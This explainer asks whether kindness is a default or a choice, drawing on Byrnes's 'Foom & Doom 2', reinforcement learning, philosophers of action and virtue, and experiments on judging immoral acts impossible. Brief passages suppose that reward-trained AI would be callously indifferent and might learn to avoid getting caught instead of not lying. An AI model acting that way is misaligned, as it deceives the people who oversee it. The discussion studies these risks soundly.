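# Is Prosocial Behaviour a Default or a Choice? Culture, Social Drives and Reinforcement Accounts of Moral Motivation

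## What is in dispute when kindness is called a default or a choice?

Prosocial behaviour means acting to benefit others or dealing with them in good faith, for example by helping, sharing, cooperating or telling the truth. Most people often behave this way, sometimes towards strangers who will never repay them, and psychologists, economists, anthropologists and philosophers disagree about why. One common view is that people absorb kindness and honesty from their surroundings, much as they absorb an accent, and then take both for granted. Another is that people are kind because, all things considered, they want to be, and would stop if they came to want something else more. The disagreement matters to anyone who wonders whether kindness would survive a change of circumstances, or whether a machine that learns by reward could become kind.

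The two descriptions were debated in the summer of 2025 in the comments under Steven Byrnes's online essay *Foom & Doom 2* (2025). Byrnes argued that future AI systems that get their abilities from reward would treat people with callous indifference unless someone invented a way to prevent it. He trained as a physicist and works on AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend, with a particular interest in how brains learn. Part of his case was that humans imitate one another because they want to. He held that this wish, though it may be unconscious or indirect, always goes back to reward, whereas a language model copies human text without wanting anything. He pointed out that people are selective about whom they copy. For example, you are more likely to try skateboarding if someone you admire takes it up, and less likely if someone you despise does.

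One reader, commenting on *Foom & Doom 2*, doubted the word "always". The reader drew on the psychologist Cecilia Heyes, who holds that children build capacities such as language and imitation through social interaction rather than inheriting them ready-made. The reader suggested that infants pick up object permanence (the understanding that a hidden thing still exists) from adults who take it for granted, with no reward involved. Prosociality might pass between generations in the same way. It would then be sturdier than reward accounts predict, apparently because a habit formed without reward would not disappear when rewards stop.

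Byrnes did not believe the story about object permanence and thought it beside the point. He had claimed that people imitate because they want to, not that infants choose what to learn because it is useful. He described two ways this happens. If I want an apple and see you take one from the cabinet, I go to the same cabinet, because you have shown me how to satisfy a desire I already had. Or I admire you, and your wanting to do something makes it start to seem like a good idea to me. On kindness, Byrnes replied that people in every culture know they could be mean or lie, so ignorance of the alternative cannot be what keeps a whole society decent. He concluded that prosociality cannot be a default assumption, and that people choose it at each encounter according to their all-things-considered desires. An all-things-considered desire is what a person most wants to do once every desire bearing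 on the act has had its effect, whether or not the person deliberated.

The reader conceded that human motivation comes from what Byrnes calls the steering subsystem, the part of the brain that houses the innate drives, and that people learn in a fundamentally different way from language models. But the reader still had two doubts.

One reader questioned whether cooperating is really a choice in a fully cooperative game, where all the players gain or lose together, or in a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of oneself. Suppose that in the dilemma each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player nothing. Ordinarily each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Against an exact copy in the same position, however, the two moves always match, so the only possible results are 3 each and 1 each. Cooperating is then the recommended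 move under both evidential decision theory, which ranks acts by how good the news of performing them would be, and functional decision theory, which selects the output of the shared decision procedure that would turn out best. The agent still seems to have a choice, since it prefers 3 to 1 and acts accordingly, and an option can be chosen even when it is plainly the best one. The fully cooperative game poses a more serious problem, because much everyday kindness may resemble it, in that nobody stands to gain by being unkind. It is true that people choose kindness in such cases, but this tells us almost nothing about what they would do under temptation.

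The reader's remaining doubt was that early imitation might shape the steering subsystem itself, so that some social drives would be learnt from culture. In this debate, a social drive normally means an innate mechanism that makes some facts about other people rewarding or unpleasant in themselves. Byrnes can accept that culture determines which norms exist and which people a child comes to admire, while the wish to fit in with them comes from an innate drive. The reader was making a stronger suggestion, that culture can alter the drives. If it can, a person might want to be kind and have absorbed that want from others, and the two descriptions would no longer conflict.

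### What "default" can mean

Byrnes's reply addressed one of at least four meanings of "default". One example that helps distinguish them is a customer who receives twenty pounds too much in change from a cashier and gives it back.

If keeping the money never occurred to her, her honesty is an *unconsidered default*, something a person does because no alternative came to mind. Byrnes gives an example in another discussion. He did not take the cash out of his wallet and shred it that day, and this was not a decision, because the idea had never crossed his mind. He thinks such habits are fragile because they last only until the idea occurs to the person. To test whether ordinary honesty is of this kind, an experimenter could interrupt people as they act and ask what else they had considered doing. It would support the claim if most answers left out the dishonest option, or if merely mentioning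 that option led some people to take it.

On this point, Byrnes's remark about cultures shows less than he suggests. He is surely right that everyone grows up knowing about lying, but people can know about an unkind option without thinking of it on a given occasion. A woman who knows all about lying can still direct a stranger to the station without a lie occurring to her.

Perhaps the customer was rushing for a train, and returning the money is what she does when she lacks the time or capacity to reflect. Returning it would then be a *fast default*. The natural test is to randomly assign some people to answer at once, or while remembering a string of digits, and let others take their time. Researchers often use one-shot games, in which strangers interact only once, so cooperating brings no later return. More cooperation from the hurried or distracted players would be evidence for a fast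 default of kindness, and less would be evidence against it. A positive result would not show that anyone had failed to think of the selfish option, since it may be on the screen throughout.

Or suppose that she grew up in a village where the shopkeeper knew her mother and people would have found out about the missing twenty by evening. She now lives in a city where they wouldn't, but she still returns the money. A *carried-over default* is a habit that someone learned under one set of incentives and continues under another. Evidence for it has to come from people whose incentives change, either because they move or because an experimenter rewards cooperation and then stops. If the habit persists only for a short while, that is weak evidence, because people need time to notice that the rules have changed. The evidence would be much stronger if people kept the habit when they plainly knew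 that nothing enforced it any longer, and kept to it more than others who had never lived under the old incentives.

Finally, her honesty may come from an *inborn default*, a disposition that develops without anyone specifically teaching or rewarding it. It need not be present at birth. Investigators would look for it in infants too young to have had much training, and in societies that raise children in very different ways. The cleanest experiment would be to raise a child with no example of kindness and no reward for it, but this is not permitted, so investigators must rely partly on comparisons with other animals. Byrnes uses a rule of thumb that many readers will find counterintuitive. When people who grew up in similar surroundings still differ in some preference, he takes this as a sign of an innate drive, because if the preference were simply a good idea that experience teaches, he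 would expect all of them to learn it. When whole cultures differ, he suspects a learned norm. He accepts that there are exceptions to this rule.

A fast response can be learned, as when soldiers drill until they respond to commands instantly. These claims are easy to confuse, though, and people are particularly prone to treating a fast response as inborn. An inborn disposition can also be slow to act, or may need some thought before it has anything to respond to, as when we feel sorry for someone only after working out how a piece of news will affect them.

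### What "choice" can mean

An act can be a choice in two senses. In the thin sense, it follows from the balance of the person's desires, whether or not she thought about it. In the thick sense, it follows from deliberation, meaning that she compared at least two courses of action and acted on the result. A man who scratches his ear while reading has chosen to do so only in the thin sense, while a woman who spends a week deciding between two job offers has chosen in both. Byrnes's mention of all-things-considered desires suggests that he meant kindness is a choice in the thin sense. If he meant that people weigh kindness against cruelty whenever they meet someone, he was wrong, as an ordinary shopping trip would show.

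In the thin sense, the claim that kindness is a choice risks being empty. If we infer what people most wanted from what they did, everything they do on purpose counts as a choice, and the claim cannot be false. It has content when we can identify their desires separately from their acts. For example, we could make helping more burdensome, or let the helper discover that the person in need once cheated her, and see whether she still helps. Her behaviour is a choice in the thin sense if it changes as her desires change, but not if it continues regardless.

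Given these meanings, several apparent conflicts between default and choice disappear. Hunger is inborn, but people still choose what to eat. A person who cooperates in a hurry has not deliberated, but she may well be doing what she most wants. An unconsidered default rules out choice in the thick sense, because nobody can compare an option that has not come to mind, but it is compatible with choice in the thin sense. The most serious conflict is between the thin sense and one version of the carried-over default, a habit that continues even after the person, on balance, wants to act otherwise. If much of human kindness were like that, Byrnes would be wrong about something important.

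### How reward could produce a wish to be kind

Byrnes's position rests on a theory of reinforcement learning, in which actions or thoughts become more likely when reward follows them. "Reward" here means a signal inside the learner, in a brain or a program, not a prize that someone hands over. The reward function is the rule that determines which situations produce the signal. In a program it is a piece of code, while in people Byrnes locates it mainly in the hypothalamus and the brainstem. His usual examples of what it contains are that eating when hungry is good and that pain is bad. These primary rewards and penalties are built in, whereas a banknote attracts people because of what they have learned it will bring.

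A learner that could respond to reward only after the event would be a poor planner, so it also keeps estimates. Write *V* for the learned value of an act, meaning the learner's current estimate of how rewarding that act will be. The simplest rule for improving the estimate is

V ← V + α(r − V)

where *r* is the reward that actually arrived and α, the learning rate, is a number between 0 and 1. The bracket measures surprise. If the reward was larger than the estimate, *V* goes up; if it was smaller, *V* goes down; and if the two agree, nothing changes. (Fuller versions add an estimate of the rewards still to come, but the idea is the same.)

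A child who expects little reward from sharing her toys might start with *V* at 0.2 and α at 0.25. She shares, her friend is delighted, and the reward is 1. The surprise is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, a quarter of that is 0.2, and the new estimate is 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4. Each further equal reward closes a quarter of the remaining gap, so after ten rewards *V* is about 0.95. If sharing then goes unrewarded three times in a row, *V* falls to about 0.40. A learner that follows only this rule will therefore lose a habit almost as readily as it acquired it once the rewards stop.

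In the example, the friend's delight rewarded the child. It may have been a primary reward, meaning that a human child finds the sight of a happy friend good in itself, like the taste of sugar. Or it may have been rewarding only because happy friends had shared their sweets with her in the past. The update rule works the same way in both cases, since it takes *r* as given. Whether people are selfish depends on what the reward function contains, so the claim that reward learning produces human values does not imply that they are.

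People judge a plan by its learned value, which can differ widely from the reward that would follow. The theory therefore also does not imply that they always pursue whatever would reward them most. Byrnes gives the example of people who refuse an addictive drug because they do not want to become addicted. The drug would be intensely rewarding, but they never take it, so their estimate of its value is never corrected, as they intend.

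It also follows that "absorbed from the culture" and "learned through reward" can both be true. A girl whose parents beam when she shares and frown when she grabs is absorbing her family's customs, and she may be learning them through reward. Heyes's *Rethinking Norm Psychology* gives parents, teachers and other living people much of the responsibility for sustaining norms, and lists reinforcement learning among its keywords. The reader's proposal further requires a kind of absorption in which reward plays no part.

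Engineers use similar words for a different thing, and people often confuse the two. In AI research, "reward learning" usually means that a program works out a reward function from evidence about what people want. In inverse reinforcement learning, the program observes what people do and looks for a reward function that would explain it. Another method trains a classifier on human judgements of good and bad outputs and uses it as the reward function for a second program. In the comments on *Foom & Doom 2*, a reader defended learned reward functions, arguing that judging behaviour is often easier than producing it. Byrnes answered that a penalty for lying cannot be distinguished from a penalty for getting caught.

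The claim about human beings explains behaviour by reward, and is either true or false of brains. The engineering infers a reward function from behaviour or judgement, and may work well or badly whether or not that claim is true. An observer can learn from a chess player's moves that she wants to win without knowing how she came to want it. Even if reward had produced every value a person has, her behaviour might not show which rewards were responsible. Suppose observers have seen a man give money to beggars, but have never seen him without his friends. Either concern for the beggars or a liking for his friends' approval would explain his giving, and the observers would need to see what he does alone to find out which it is.

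### Three explanations of a kind act

In a separate discussion of where empathy comes from, Byrnes described three ways a creature that learns by reward might come to behave kindly. All three lead to the same behaviour while kindness benefits the creature, but to different behaviour once it no longer does.

Self-interest is the simplest motive for kindness. The person has learned that acting kindly eventually brings nonsocial rewards, such as better food and less pain. Byrnes associates this motive with flattery and insincerity, and says we are right to distrust it because such a person will turn on us when the situation changes. In *Foom & Doom 2*, he describes how the world looks to someone with no other motive. She sees a man named Ahmed in a queue and learns that he wants ice cream, that people who queue there get it after a few minutes, and that nobody minds. She may understand Ahmed's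 thoughts and feelings very well, as a hunter understands a deer. But this gives her no reason to queue unless she already wants ice cream, and it doesn't make her care whether Ahmed gets his.

Most people looking at the same queue would also notice, say, that Ahmed seems sad, and would feel a little sorry for him. Byrnes's second explanation attributes this to an innate social drive that can make another person's happiness rewarding in itself. The discussion under his companion essay, *Social drives 2*, focuses on two candidates, which he calls sympathy reward and approval reward. Roughly, these make us care about other people's welfare and about their good opinion of us, respectively. A person with such drives has no reason to turn on a friend just because the friend is no longer useful.

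The remaining explanation is an over-generalised habit. A child learns to be kind because kindness is rewarded, and then goes on being kind in situations where it is not. The child's kindness starts from self-interest, like the flatterer's, but becomes as dependable as a friend's.

Byrnes accepts that self-interest and innate drives both operate in human life, but he considers the drives the more reliable source of kindness. He does not believe that people cooperate out of over-generalised habit, because he thinks adults notice when circumstances differ and adjust. In *Foom & Doom 2* he calls it a misconception that an agent who gains by cooperating in 95% of situations will therefore cooperate in the other 5%, a point he had been arguing with Matthew Barnett, another writer on AI.

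The update rule shows more clearly how the three differ. For the self-interested person, every *r* comes from non-social sources, and she keeps separate estimates for "helping when it will be repaid" and "helping when it will not", so she helps only when she expects repayment. For the person with a social drive, some of the reward comes from the other's welfare or approval, and it can still arrive when no repayment does. The over-generaliser has the same sources of reward as the self-interested person, but she uses a single estimate for both kinds of helping, and frequent repayments keep it high. The dispute over habit is therefore largely about how finely people distinguish social situations, while the dispute over drives is about what is in the reward function. The reader's original suggestion, that people absorb kindness without any reward, fits none of the three, because each begins with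 a primary reward of some kind.

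## Can an act be a choice if the person never deliberated?

Two people can behave equally well while only one of them struggles. In Book VII of *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle says that a temperate person has no bad desires to resist, whereas a continent person has them but does not act on them. He was thinking of bodily pleasures such as food and sex, but modern philosophers usually extend the contrast to virtue in general, as Haug (2022) notes in *Silencing, Psychological Conflict, and the Distinction between Virtue and Self-Control*.

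The contrast also applies to honesty. Suppose the customer makes the mistake about money this time, paying for a sandwich with two ten-pound notes that have stuck together. The cashier peels them apart and hands the spare one back without a thought, though she could have pocketed it and nobody would have known. If she resembles Aristotle's temperate person, the note does not tempt her, whereas a continent colleague would have wanted it, perhaps badly, and returned it anyway.

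You might say that only the colleague made a choice, since only she had anything to decide. Aristotle's terms in *Nicomachean Ethics* partly support this. He defined choice as deliberate desire for something in our power, and he held that acts done on the spur of the moment are voluntary but not chosen. He counted an act as voluntary if it originates in the agent and she knows the particular circumstances, such as what she is doing and to whom. He thought children and animals act voluntarily but do not choose. His "voluntary" is therefore close to the thin sense of choice, in which an act follows from the balance of a person's desires, and his "choice" is close to the thick sense, which requires deliberation.

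But Aristotle thought that an act done without deliberating is no less our own. He pointed out that deliberation has to stop somewhere, and that we simply perceive some things, such as whether a loaf is properly baked. He also thought that a man who stays calm in a sudden alarm shows his character better than one who stays calm in a danger he foresaw, because the second man had time to calculate. By that reasoning, the cashier's instant honesty is better evidence of her character than her colleague's considered honesty would be of his or hers.

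Aristotle thought that we are partly responsible for our characters because we form them by acting voluntarily. If so, perhaps the cashier chose her honesty years ago. This would be hard to show of a trait she acquired at the age of four, but Harry Frankfurt (2005), in *Taking Ourselves Seriously*, argues that we don't need to show it, because a person becomes responsible for a disposition by identifying with it now, whether or not she caused it. He says that accepting our own attitudes in this way is largely our "default condition", so a default of this kind is compatible with choice.

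### Judging an act best and wanting it most

Byrnes says that people act on their all-things-considered desires, which is close to a phrase the philosopher Donald Davidson used in "How Is Weakness of the Will Possible?" (1970). Weakness of will is acting freely and intentionally against one's better judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* explains that a "better judgement" here is a judgement about which option is better overall, and it need not be wise. Plato's Socrates thought that nobody acts this way. Davidson thought that people do, and he wanted to know how this is possible given two claims he found hard to deny. The first is that if people are free to do either of two things and intentionally do one of them, they do the one they want more. The second is that if they judge one of the two to be better, they want it more. Together these claims seem to rule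 out weakness of will.

Davidson's solution, as MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes explain, was to distinguish two forms of judgement. A conditional judgement ranks options relative to some considerations, as in "given everything I know, returning the note is best". An unconditional judgement, such as "keeping the note is best", has no "given". For Davidson, an unconditional judgement amounts to an intention. A rational person bases it on the conditional judgement that takes everything into account, but a person can also base it on one that covers only some considerations. Suppose the cashier judges that, given everything she knows, returning the note is best, but then dwells on her rent, concludes unconditionally that keeping it is best, and keeps it. She is irrational, but she has not contradicted herself, because the two judgements have different forms.

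*Plato, Hare and Davidson on akrasia* (1980), whose title uses the Greek word for weakness of will, objects that this only rephrases the problem. It instead gives up the claim that a person who judges one act better than another also wants to do it more. That seems the simpler explanation. A smoker lighting another cigarette often seems to want it more than she wants to stop, even while she thinks stopping would be better.

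On either diagnosis, Davidson's all-things-considered *judgement* differs from Byrnes's all-things-considered *desire*. The judgement is about what would be best, and a person can act against it. The desire is whatever she most wants once everything has had its effect, so she can act against it only if something other than desire moves her. Byrnes discussed a prisoner under torture, whose pain pushes him to reveal a secret and whose wish for admiration pushes him to keep it. Byrnes said the prisoner will do whatever seems most motivating in the end. The prisoner's opinion about what he ought to do matters only to the extent that it affects his motivation.

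The cashier who pockets the note therefore acts on her all-things-considered desire and against her all-things-considered judgement. Conversely, someone might judge that she ought to be harsh but be unable to help being kind. Byrnes can call kindness a choice without claiming that kind people have concluded it is best.

### Why a good person might not weigh the reasons

Some philosophers think deliberating can itself be a fault. Bernard Williams worried that moral theories alienate people from what they care about most deeply, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* (2006) explains. In a case from his "Persons, Character and Morality" (1976), retold in the You On AI Encyclopedia's *One Thought Too Many*, a man can save either his drowning wife or a stranger. He saves his wife and justifies himself by saying that impartial morality permits people to prefer their loved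 ones in an emergency. Williams replied that this justification contains one thought too many. The man's wife might have hoped that he would save her simply because she was his wife.

The point applies less well to the cashier. She has no special attachment to the customer, who would hardly be hurt to learn that she had thought about the rules first. Williams's case does show that not deliberating can be part of what makes a motive good. The husband who jumps in without asking what morality permits still jumps because he wants to save his wife, so he chooses to in the thin sense.

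John McDowell's argument is more general, and it does cover strangers. In *Virtue and Reason* (1979), McDowell denies that a kind person acts from blind habit. She acts because she sees that the situation requires it, and if she needed a further incentive, such as a good reputation, her act would not count as kind. Suppose a brave soldier weighs the danger as a reason to run away and finds his reason to stay stronger. McDowell asks why we should not then picture him as feeling an inclination to run, in proportion to the weight he gives the danger. But a man who overcomes such an inclination is merely continent, so this picture removes the difference between virtue and continence. McDowell concludes that for a virtuous person the requirement *silences* the contrary reasons, so that they do not count as reasons at all in that situation.

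On this view, the value of the ten-pound note gives the cashier no reason to keep it, though it would be a good reason to pick up a note lying on an empty beach. She has therefore not decided that honesty is worth more than ten pounds.

The usual objection is that acting virtuously can mean giving up something of real value. If the cashier cannot afford her son's school trip, she may reasonably be sorry to lose the money when she returns the note. Haug agrees that silencing is therefore the wrong ideal for human beings, but he argues that philosophers who reject it cannot keep Aristotle's sharp contrast between virtue and self-control either. Once we allow that a virtuous person can see the value of what she gives up and regret losing it, we have no principled reason to deny that it can also tempt her. Virtue and self-control would then differ only in degree. This is a more believable description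 of actual people, since most would feel a slight pull from a ten-pound note and a stronger one from a thousand pounds.

McDowell also held that the virtuous person's perception is enough to move her, without a separate desire. Sinhababu (2016), in *Virtue, Desire, and Silencing Reasons*, offers an explanation based on desire instead. Hunger directs a person's attention to food, and he thinks a virtuous person's desires direct her attention to moral reasons in the same way. If he is right, a strong enough concern for the customer could keep the cashier's mind off the money. Her failure to weigh the two would then result from what she wants, so it would not be evidence that her desires played no part.

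Frankfurt reaches a similar conclusion about reasons. He imagines a father who adores his son and is suddenly struck by a desire to kill him. Unlike McDowell's virtuous person, the father feels the desire, but he rejects it and gives it no place in the ordering of his preferences. Frankfurt concludes that the desire gives him no reason at all to shoot. He finds it preposterous to say that it gives the father a weak reason, which his love outweighs.

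Frankfurt also thought there are acts we cannot bring ourselves to will. His example was Martin Luther's "I can do no other". *Volitional Necessity and Volitional Shift* points out that Luther knew he was in one sense able to do what he said he could not. He cared too much to do it. According to a *Book Review* of Frankfurt's essays, posted on the online forum LessWrong, people in this position do not typically feel that something has overcome their will.

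The cashier might likewise tell a friend that she "couldn't" keep the note, although she was physically able to. For Frankfurt, this would not make her act less free, because a person acts freely when she does something simply because she wants to. He adds that we cannot start or stop loving something merely by deciding to. The cashier may therefore choose to return the note without having chosen to care about other people's money. In that case, returning the note is a choice even though the caring behind it is a default.

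### Huckleberry Finn's good deed

In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn travels down the Mississippi with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. Huck has grown up believing that helping Jim means stealing from his owner, and he resolves to turn Jim in. But when slave-catchers question him, he finds he can't do it and lies to protect Jim. Afterwards he thinks he has done wrong. By Davidson's definition Huck is weak-willed, yet most readers admire him for what he did.

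Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder, in *In Praise of Desire* (2014), think the readers are right. Their account rests on intrinsic desires, or desires for something for its own sake. Badhwar (2016), in *Comments on In Praise of Desire*, explains that on their view these desires, rather than deliberation or the recognition of reasons, explain or justify what we do. According to Koi's *Review of In Praise of Desire*, they hold that a person is moral if she acts on an intrinsic desire for the right thing. Arpaly and Schroeder argue that Huck deserves praise because he shows good will in protecting Jim, and that his mistaken opinion about what he ought to do does not cancel it.

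Arpaly and Schroeder do not ask whether Huck approves of his desire, or would approve of it if he were fully rational. This separates them from Frankfurt, whose account fits Huck badly. Huck regards his reluctance to betray Jim as a failing. If he thoroughly rejected it, Frankfurt would have to treat it as an outside force that moved him against his will, even though it seems to be the best thing about him.

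Whether the cashier deserves credit would then depend on what she wanted for its own sake. She deserves some if she wanted the customer to have what was his, even though she did not think about it, but none if she only wanted to avoid trouble when the manager counted the till. In the second case, deliberating for an hour would not have earned her any credit.

On Arpaly and Schroeder's account, we can't simply credit people with whatever desire would make their acts look good, because an intrinsic desire is more than an impulse to act. It is a state of the brain that also commonly affects what a person feels, notices and learns (Schroeder had earlier linked desire with reward in *Three Faces of Desire*). So if the cashier cares about her customers, we should expect her to notice when the shop overcharges them, and to be upset if she finds the spare note in the till after the customer has gone.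 If she never notices and is never upset, we should doubt that she cares, no matter how many notes she returns.

### Does an agent choose when it plays against its own copy?

One reader asked Byrnes whether an agent that cooperates with an exact copy of itself in a prisoner's dilemma is really making a choice. Since the copy always makes the same move, the agent's payoff can only be 3, if both cooperate, or 1, if both defect.

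The answer depends on whether we mean choosing an act or a policy. An agent choosing an act can treat the copy's move as fixed and compare what it would gain from each of its own moves. It then does better by defecting, as in the ordinary game. Causal decision theory ranks acts by what they would cause, so it recommends defection. Two copies that follow this recommendation get 1 each.

A policy is a rule for what to do whenever a certain kind of situation arises. An agent considering how to treat exact copies of itself can compare two simple policies, always cooperating, which gets it 3, and always defecting, which gets it 1. Even a follower of causal decision theory would prefer to cooperate if she could bind herself before being copied, since her decision would then cause both moves. Once the copy exists, causal decision theory recommends defecting, while evidential and functional decision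 theory still recommend cooperating. The theories disagree about which option is rational, but an agent that compares the policies and adopts the better one has still chosen a policy, and it carries out that choice when it later cooperates.

Frankfurt would say that an agent whose program fixes the result can still choose, because prior causes do not make an act unfree if they work through the agent's preferences. We can check whether they do by changing the payoffs. Suppose mutual defection now gives each player 4 and everything else stays the same. An agent that cooperated because it preferred 3 to 1 will switch to defecting, because it prefers 4 to 3. A program that prints "cooperate" whatever the payoffs will still print it, and we have no reason to say that it ever chose.

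The cashier and her customer are not copies, but she too may be following a policy, such as "give back what isn't mine". If she adopted it after some thought, perhaps because she stole something at sixteen and was ashamed, she chose the policy in the thick sense, though not each act that follows from it. Most people probably pick up such policies from their parents and never examine them. If she did too, returning the note is a choice only in the thin sense, and only if she would drop the policy once she no longer wanted what it achieves.

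### Is it trivial to say that people do what they most want?

Aristotle considered the argument that pleasant and noble things compel us to pursue them. He replied that every act would then be compulsory, since everyone does everything for the sake of such things. The word "compulsory" would then no longer distinguish some acts from others. Byrnes's claim may have the same problem, since the cashier who steals the note is doing what she most wants just as much as the one who returns it.

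The best defence of the claim is that it still predicts that behaviour will change when desires do. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Frankfurt II* explains that this idea is also part of Frankfurt's account of free action. Suppose the cashier returns notes because she likes her customers. She should then be less likely to return one to a man who has just insulted her. If she wants her manager's approval instead, the insult should make no difference, but she should start keeping notes once she learns that the security camera is broken. The thief also acts on her desires, but different changes would alter what she does.

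The prediction could turn out to be false. A man who has recently moved house may find himself driving to his old address, though he has no wish to go there. Suppose the cashier had lost all interest in her customers, her honesty and her manager's opinion, and neither her feelings nor her attention showed any sign of it. If she still returned every spare note for months, knowing that she could keep it, her honesty would resemble the drive to the old address, and Byrnes would be wrong about her. He could not save his claim by insisting that she must have wanted to return the notes, because that would make it empty after all.

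The prediction is about what happens when a virtuous cashier's concern for the customer weakens, as well as when the temptation grows. If McDowell is right about silencing, a larger sum of money may leave her as unmoved as a small one, so an experimenter who raised only the sum and saw no effect would not have shown that her honesty was automatic. We also can't infer from the prediction where her concern came from. Her behaviour could respond to changes in that concern just as readily if she absorbed it from her parents as if it came from an innate drive.

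An act can pass this test even if the person never thought of the alternative. Suppose the cashier never thinks of keeping the note. If desires direct attention, as Sinhababu, Arpaly and Schroeder all believe, she might well have thought of it if she had been desperate for money. Her honesty would then be both an unconsidered default and, in the thin sense, a choice. How often people do think of the dishonest option is a question for experiments.

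## Does the unkind option come to mind?

Knowing about an option does not always bring it to mind. Byrnes was surely right that people everywhere know they could be mean or dishonest. Most of us lock our doors because we know theft is possible, but a person can do this for thirty years without considering burgling a neighbour.

### Judging a wrong act impossible

*Morality Constrains the Default Representation of What Is Possible* (Phillips and Cushman, 2017) provides the best-known evidence that people don't consider immoral options. Participants read short stories about someone with a problem and judged whether it would be possible or impossible for that person to do various things. In one story, which Phillips (2017) describes in a blog post, Josh's car breaks down on the way to the airport. The acts to judge included hailing a taxi (ordinary), banging on the car to try to fix it (unlikely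 to work), teleporting to the airport (physically impossible), sneaking onto public transport (immoral) and selling the car in exchange for a lift (irrational). The stories included 144 such acts in all. Half the participants had to answer within a second and a half, while the others had time to reflect.

The hurried participants were much more likely to call immoral acts impossible. In TheScienceBreaker's *By default, people treat immoral actions as impossible*, Phillips says that people under time pressure called immoral and irrational acts impossible almost 40% of the time, but rarely did so after reflection. The Harvard Gazette's *Me, steal?* (2017) reports that people called as many as half of the immoral acts impossible when hurried and a quarter when not. Both accounts show a gap in the same direction, but its size is uncertain. In both, hurried people still called immoral acts possible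 at least half the time.

Watkins and Brandt (2019) replicated the effect in *The moral landscape of war*, a registered report, meaning that a journal reviewed the design before they collected data. They also tested whether war, in which it is permissible to kill enemy combatants, would change what seems possible. The effect depended on how immoral the act was, so torturing a child differed from killing a person, but they did not find the influence of war they had expected.

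It is tempting to conclude that people seldom think of doing wrong. However, the participants did not have to think of anything, because the experimenters had put the immoral act on the screen. The results tell us how people classify such an act once they have met it, and only indirectly whether it would have occurred to them. (Nor do they tell us whether hurried people behave better, which is a matter for experiments with real money at stake.)

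The participants were also judging other people. In Medical Xpress' *The impossibility of immorality* (2017), Phillips suggests that we switch between two ways of thinking about what can happen. Morality constrains the first, which we use to govern our own acts and to think about people close to us. The second lets us foresee wrongdoing, because never expecting it would be dangerous. This would explain how the woman with the locked door can know about burglary without considering it herself. But Josh is a stranger, so you would expect participants to think about him in the second way, and when hurried they often did not.

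Another worry is that "impossible" might just mean "not allowed", as in "you can't wear that to a funeral". *Moral judgments reflect default representations of possibility* (Acierno, Mischel and Phillips, 2022) provides some evidence that people confuse such questions when they hurry. The study used 240 acts in 12 stories. In one story, a mother discovers that the cake she has baked for her son's class contains nuts, which one of the children is allergic to. Different participants answered different questions about each act, such as whether it was morally acceptable, whether it should be done, or whether others would approve of it. For immoral acts, the average correlation between the answers to different questions was 0.83 when people answered quickly, but only 0.23 when they took longer. Hurried people were also more likely to say that merely improbable acts, such as finding a nut-free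 cake in the house, were not permissible.

Nobody who stopped to think would consider it wrong to discover a cake. Acierno and colleagues take the pattern to show that quick moral judgements draw on a default sense of what is possible. A more modest reading is that people with one second to answer say "no" to anything that seems off, whatever the question. Both readings are compatible with a rough early sorting of acts into those worth considering and those not, but only the first implies that hurried people actually believe theft is impossible.

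### Children who say that nobody can cheat

Young children deny that people can do wrong, even when the children are not rushed. Shtulman and Phillips asked children aged 3 to 10 whether acts such as lying to a parent or wearing pyjamas to school could happen. The younger ones said about half could not, according to *Children's Judgments of Possibility Align With Their Judgments of Actuality* (Pabla, Shtulman and Friedman, 2025). Upbringing may affect how long this lasts. In an earlier comparison that Pabla and colleagues describe, older American children accepted that a person who normally follows social rules could choose to break them, but Nepalese children often denied it up to the age of 11.

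The children might have taken "could" to mean "is allowed to". To test this, Pabla and colleagues asked 159 Canadian children aged 4 to 7 about cheating in a game, breaking a plate on purpose, ripping up someone's drawing and tripping someone. They asked half the children the usual question, whether someone could do this in real life, and the others whether anyone ever had, which has nothing to do with permission. In both groups, four-year-olds mostly said no, and children mostly said yes only from the age of about six and a third. In a second experiment, 61 children aged 5 to 7 were told that somebody claimed to have done such a thing, and they said the claim could be true only about half the time. The researchers conclude that when children say nobody could do these things, they mean this literally.

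This is strange, because young children lie, cheat and hit, and they complain when others do. Pabla and colleagues suggest that a question about people in general leads children to consult a belief such as "people cannot steal" instead of their memories. If so, a boy may trip his brother in the morning and tell a psychologist later that day that nobody has ever tripped anyone. The boy thought of tripping his brother despite believing it impossible, so an adult's quick answer of "impossible" is weak evidence that the idea would not occur to her when she had something to gain.

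### Generating options and comparing them

Better evidence comes from research on how options arise. *Why we should talk about option generation in decision-making research* defines option generation as mentally representing possible actions in pursuit of a goal. This process has to be selective, because Josh could do infinitely many things beside his broken car and would miss his flight if he considered even a thousand of them. *How we know what not to think* (Phillips, Morris and Cushman, 2019) reviews research across the cognitive sciences and concludes that people by default consider acts that are both likely to occur and generally valuable.

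Adam Morris, Phillips and two colleagues then tested an account of how people do this, in nine experiments published in 2021 and summarised in Dartmouth's *Latest Works*. People first come up with a few candidates, using stored estimates of how well each has worked in the past. Using these estimates requires no fresh thought, but they influence which candidates come up even when past success is irrelevant to the task. People then compare these candidates more carefully, judging how good each would be in the present case.

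An act *a* has a general value *G(a)*, which is the stored estimate, and a value *V(a, s)* in the present situation *s*. In a simple version of the account, a person considers only the two or three acts with the highest *G* and does whichever of those has the highest *V*. An act with a low *G* is never considered, however high its *V*.

Suppose Tom is twenty pounds short for a friend's birthday dinner tonight. He has his elderly neighbour's bank card, because he withdraws cash for her, and she never checks her statements. The values below are invented, but they include everything Tom cares about, such as his neighbour's loss and the guilt he would feel.

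| What Tom could do | General value | Value tonight |
|---|---|---|
| Borrow from his sister | 6 | 1 (she has just lost her job) |
| Ask his friend to let him pay next week | 5 | 3 (a little embarrassing) |
| Sell his old headphones | 2 | 2 (there is hardly time) |
| Withdraw an extra £20 from his neighbour's account | −4 | 5 (nobody would find out) |

If Tom thinks of only two options, they are borrowing from his sister, which has a value of 1, and paying his friend next week, which has a value of 3. He compares them and asks his friend to wait. He would have taken the money, which has a value of 5, if he had thought of it.

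Tom's honesty here is an unconsidered default, which is hard to fit into Byrnes's description. Tom did what he most wanted among the options he considered, but he would have wanted something else more if he had considered them all. His desire was hardly all-things-considered, because he wanted easy money but never thought of stealing it. Tom also differs from McDowell's virtuous person, who can be fully aware of the money and still see no reason to take it.

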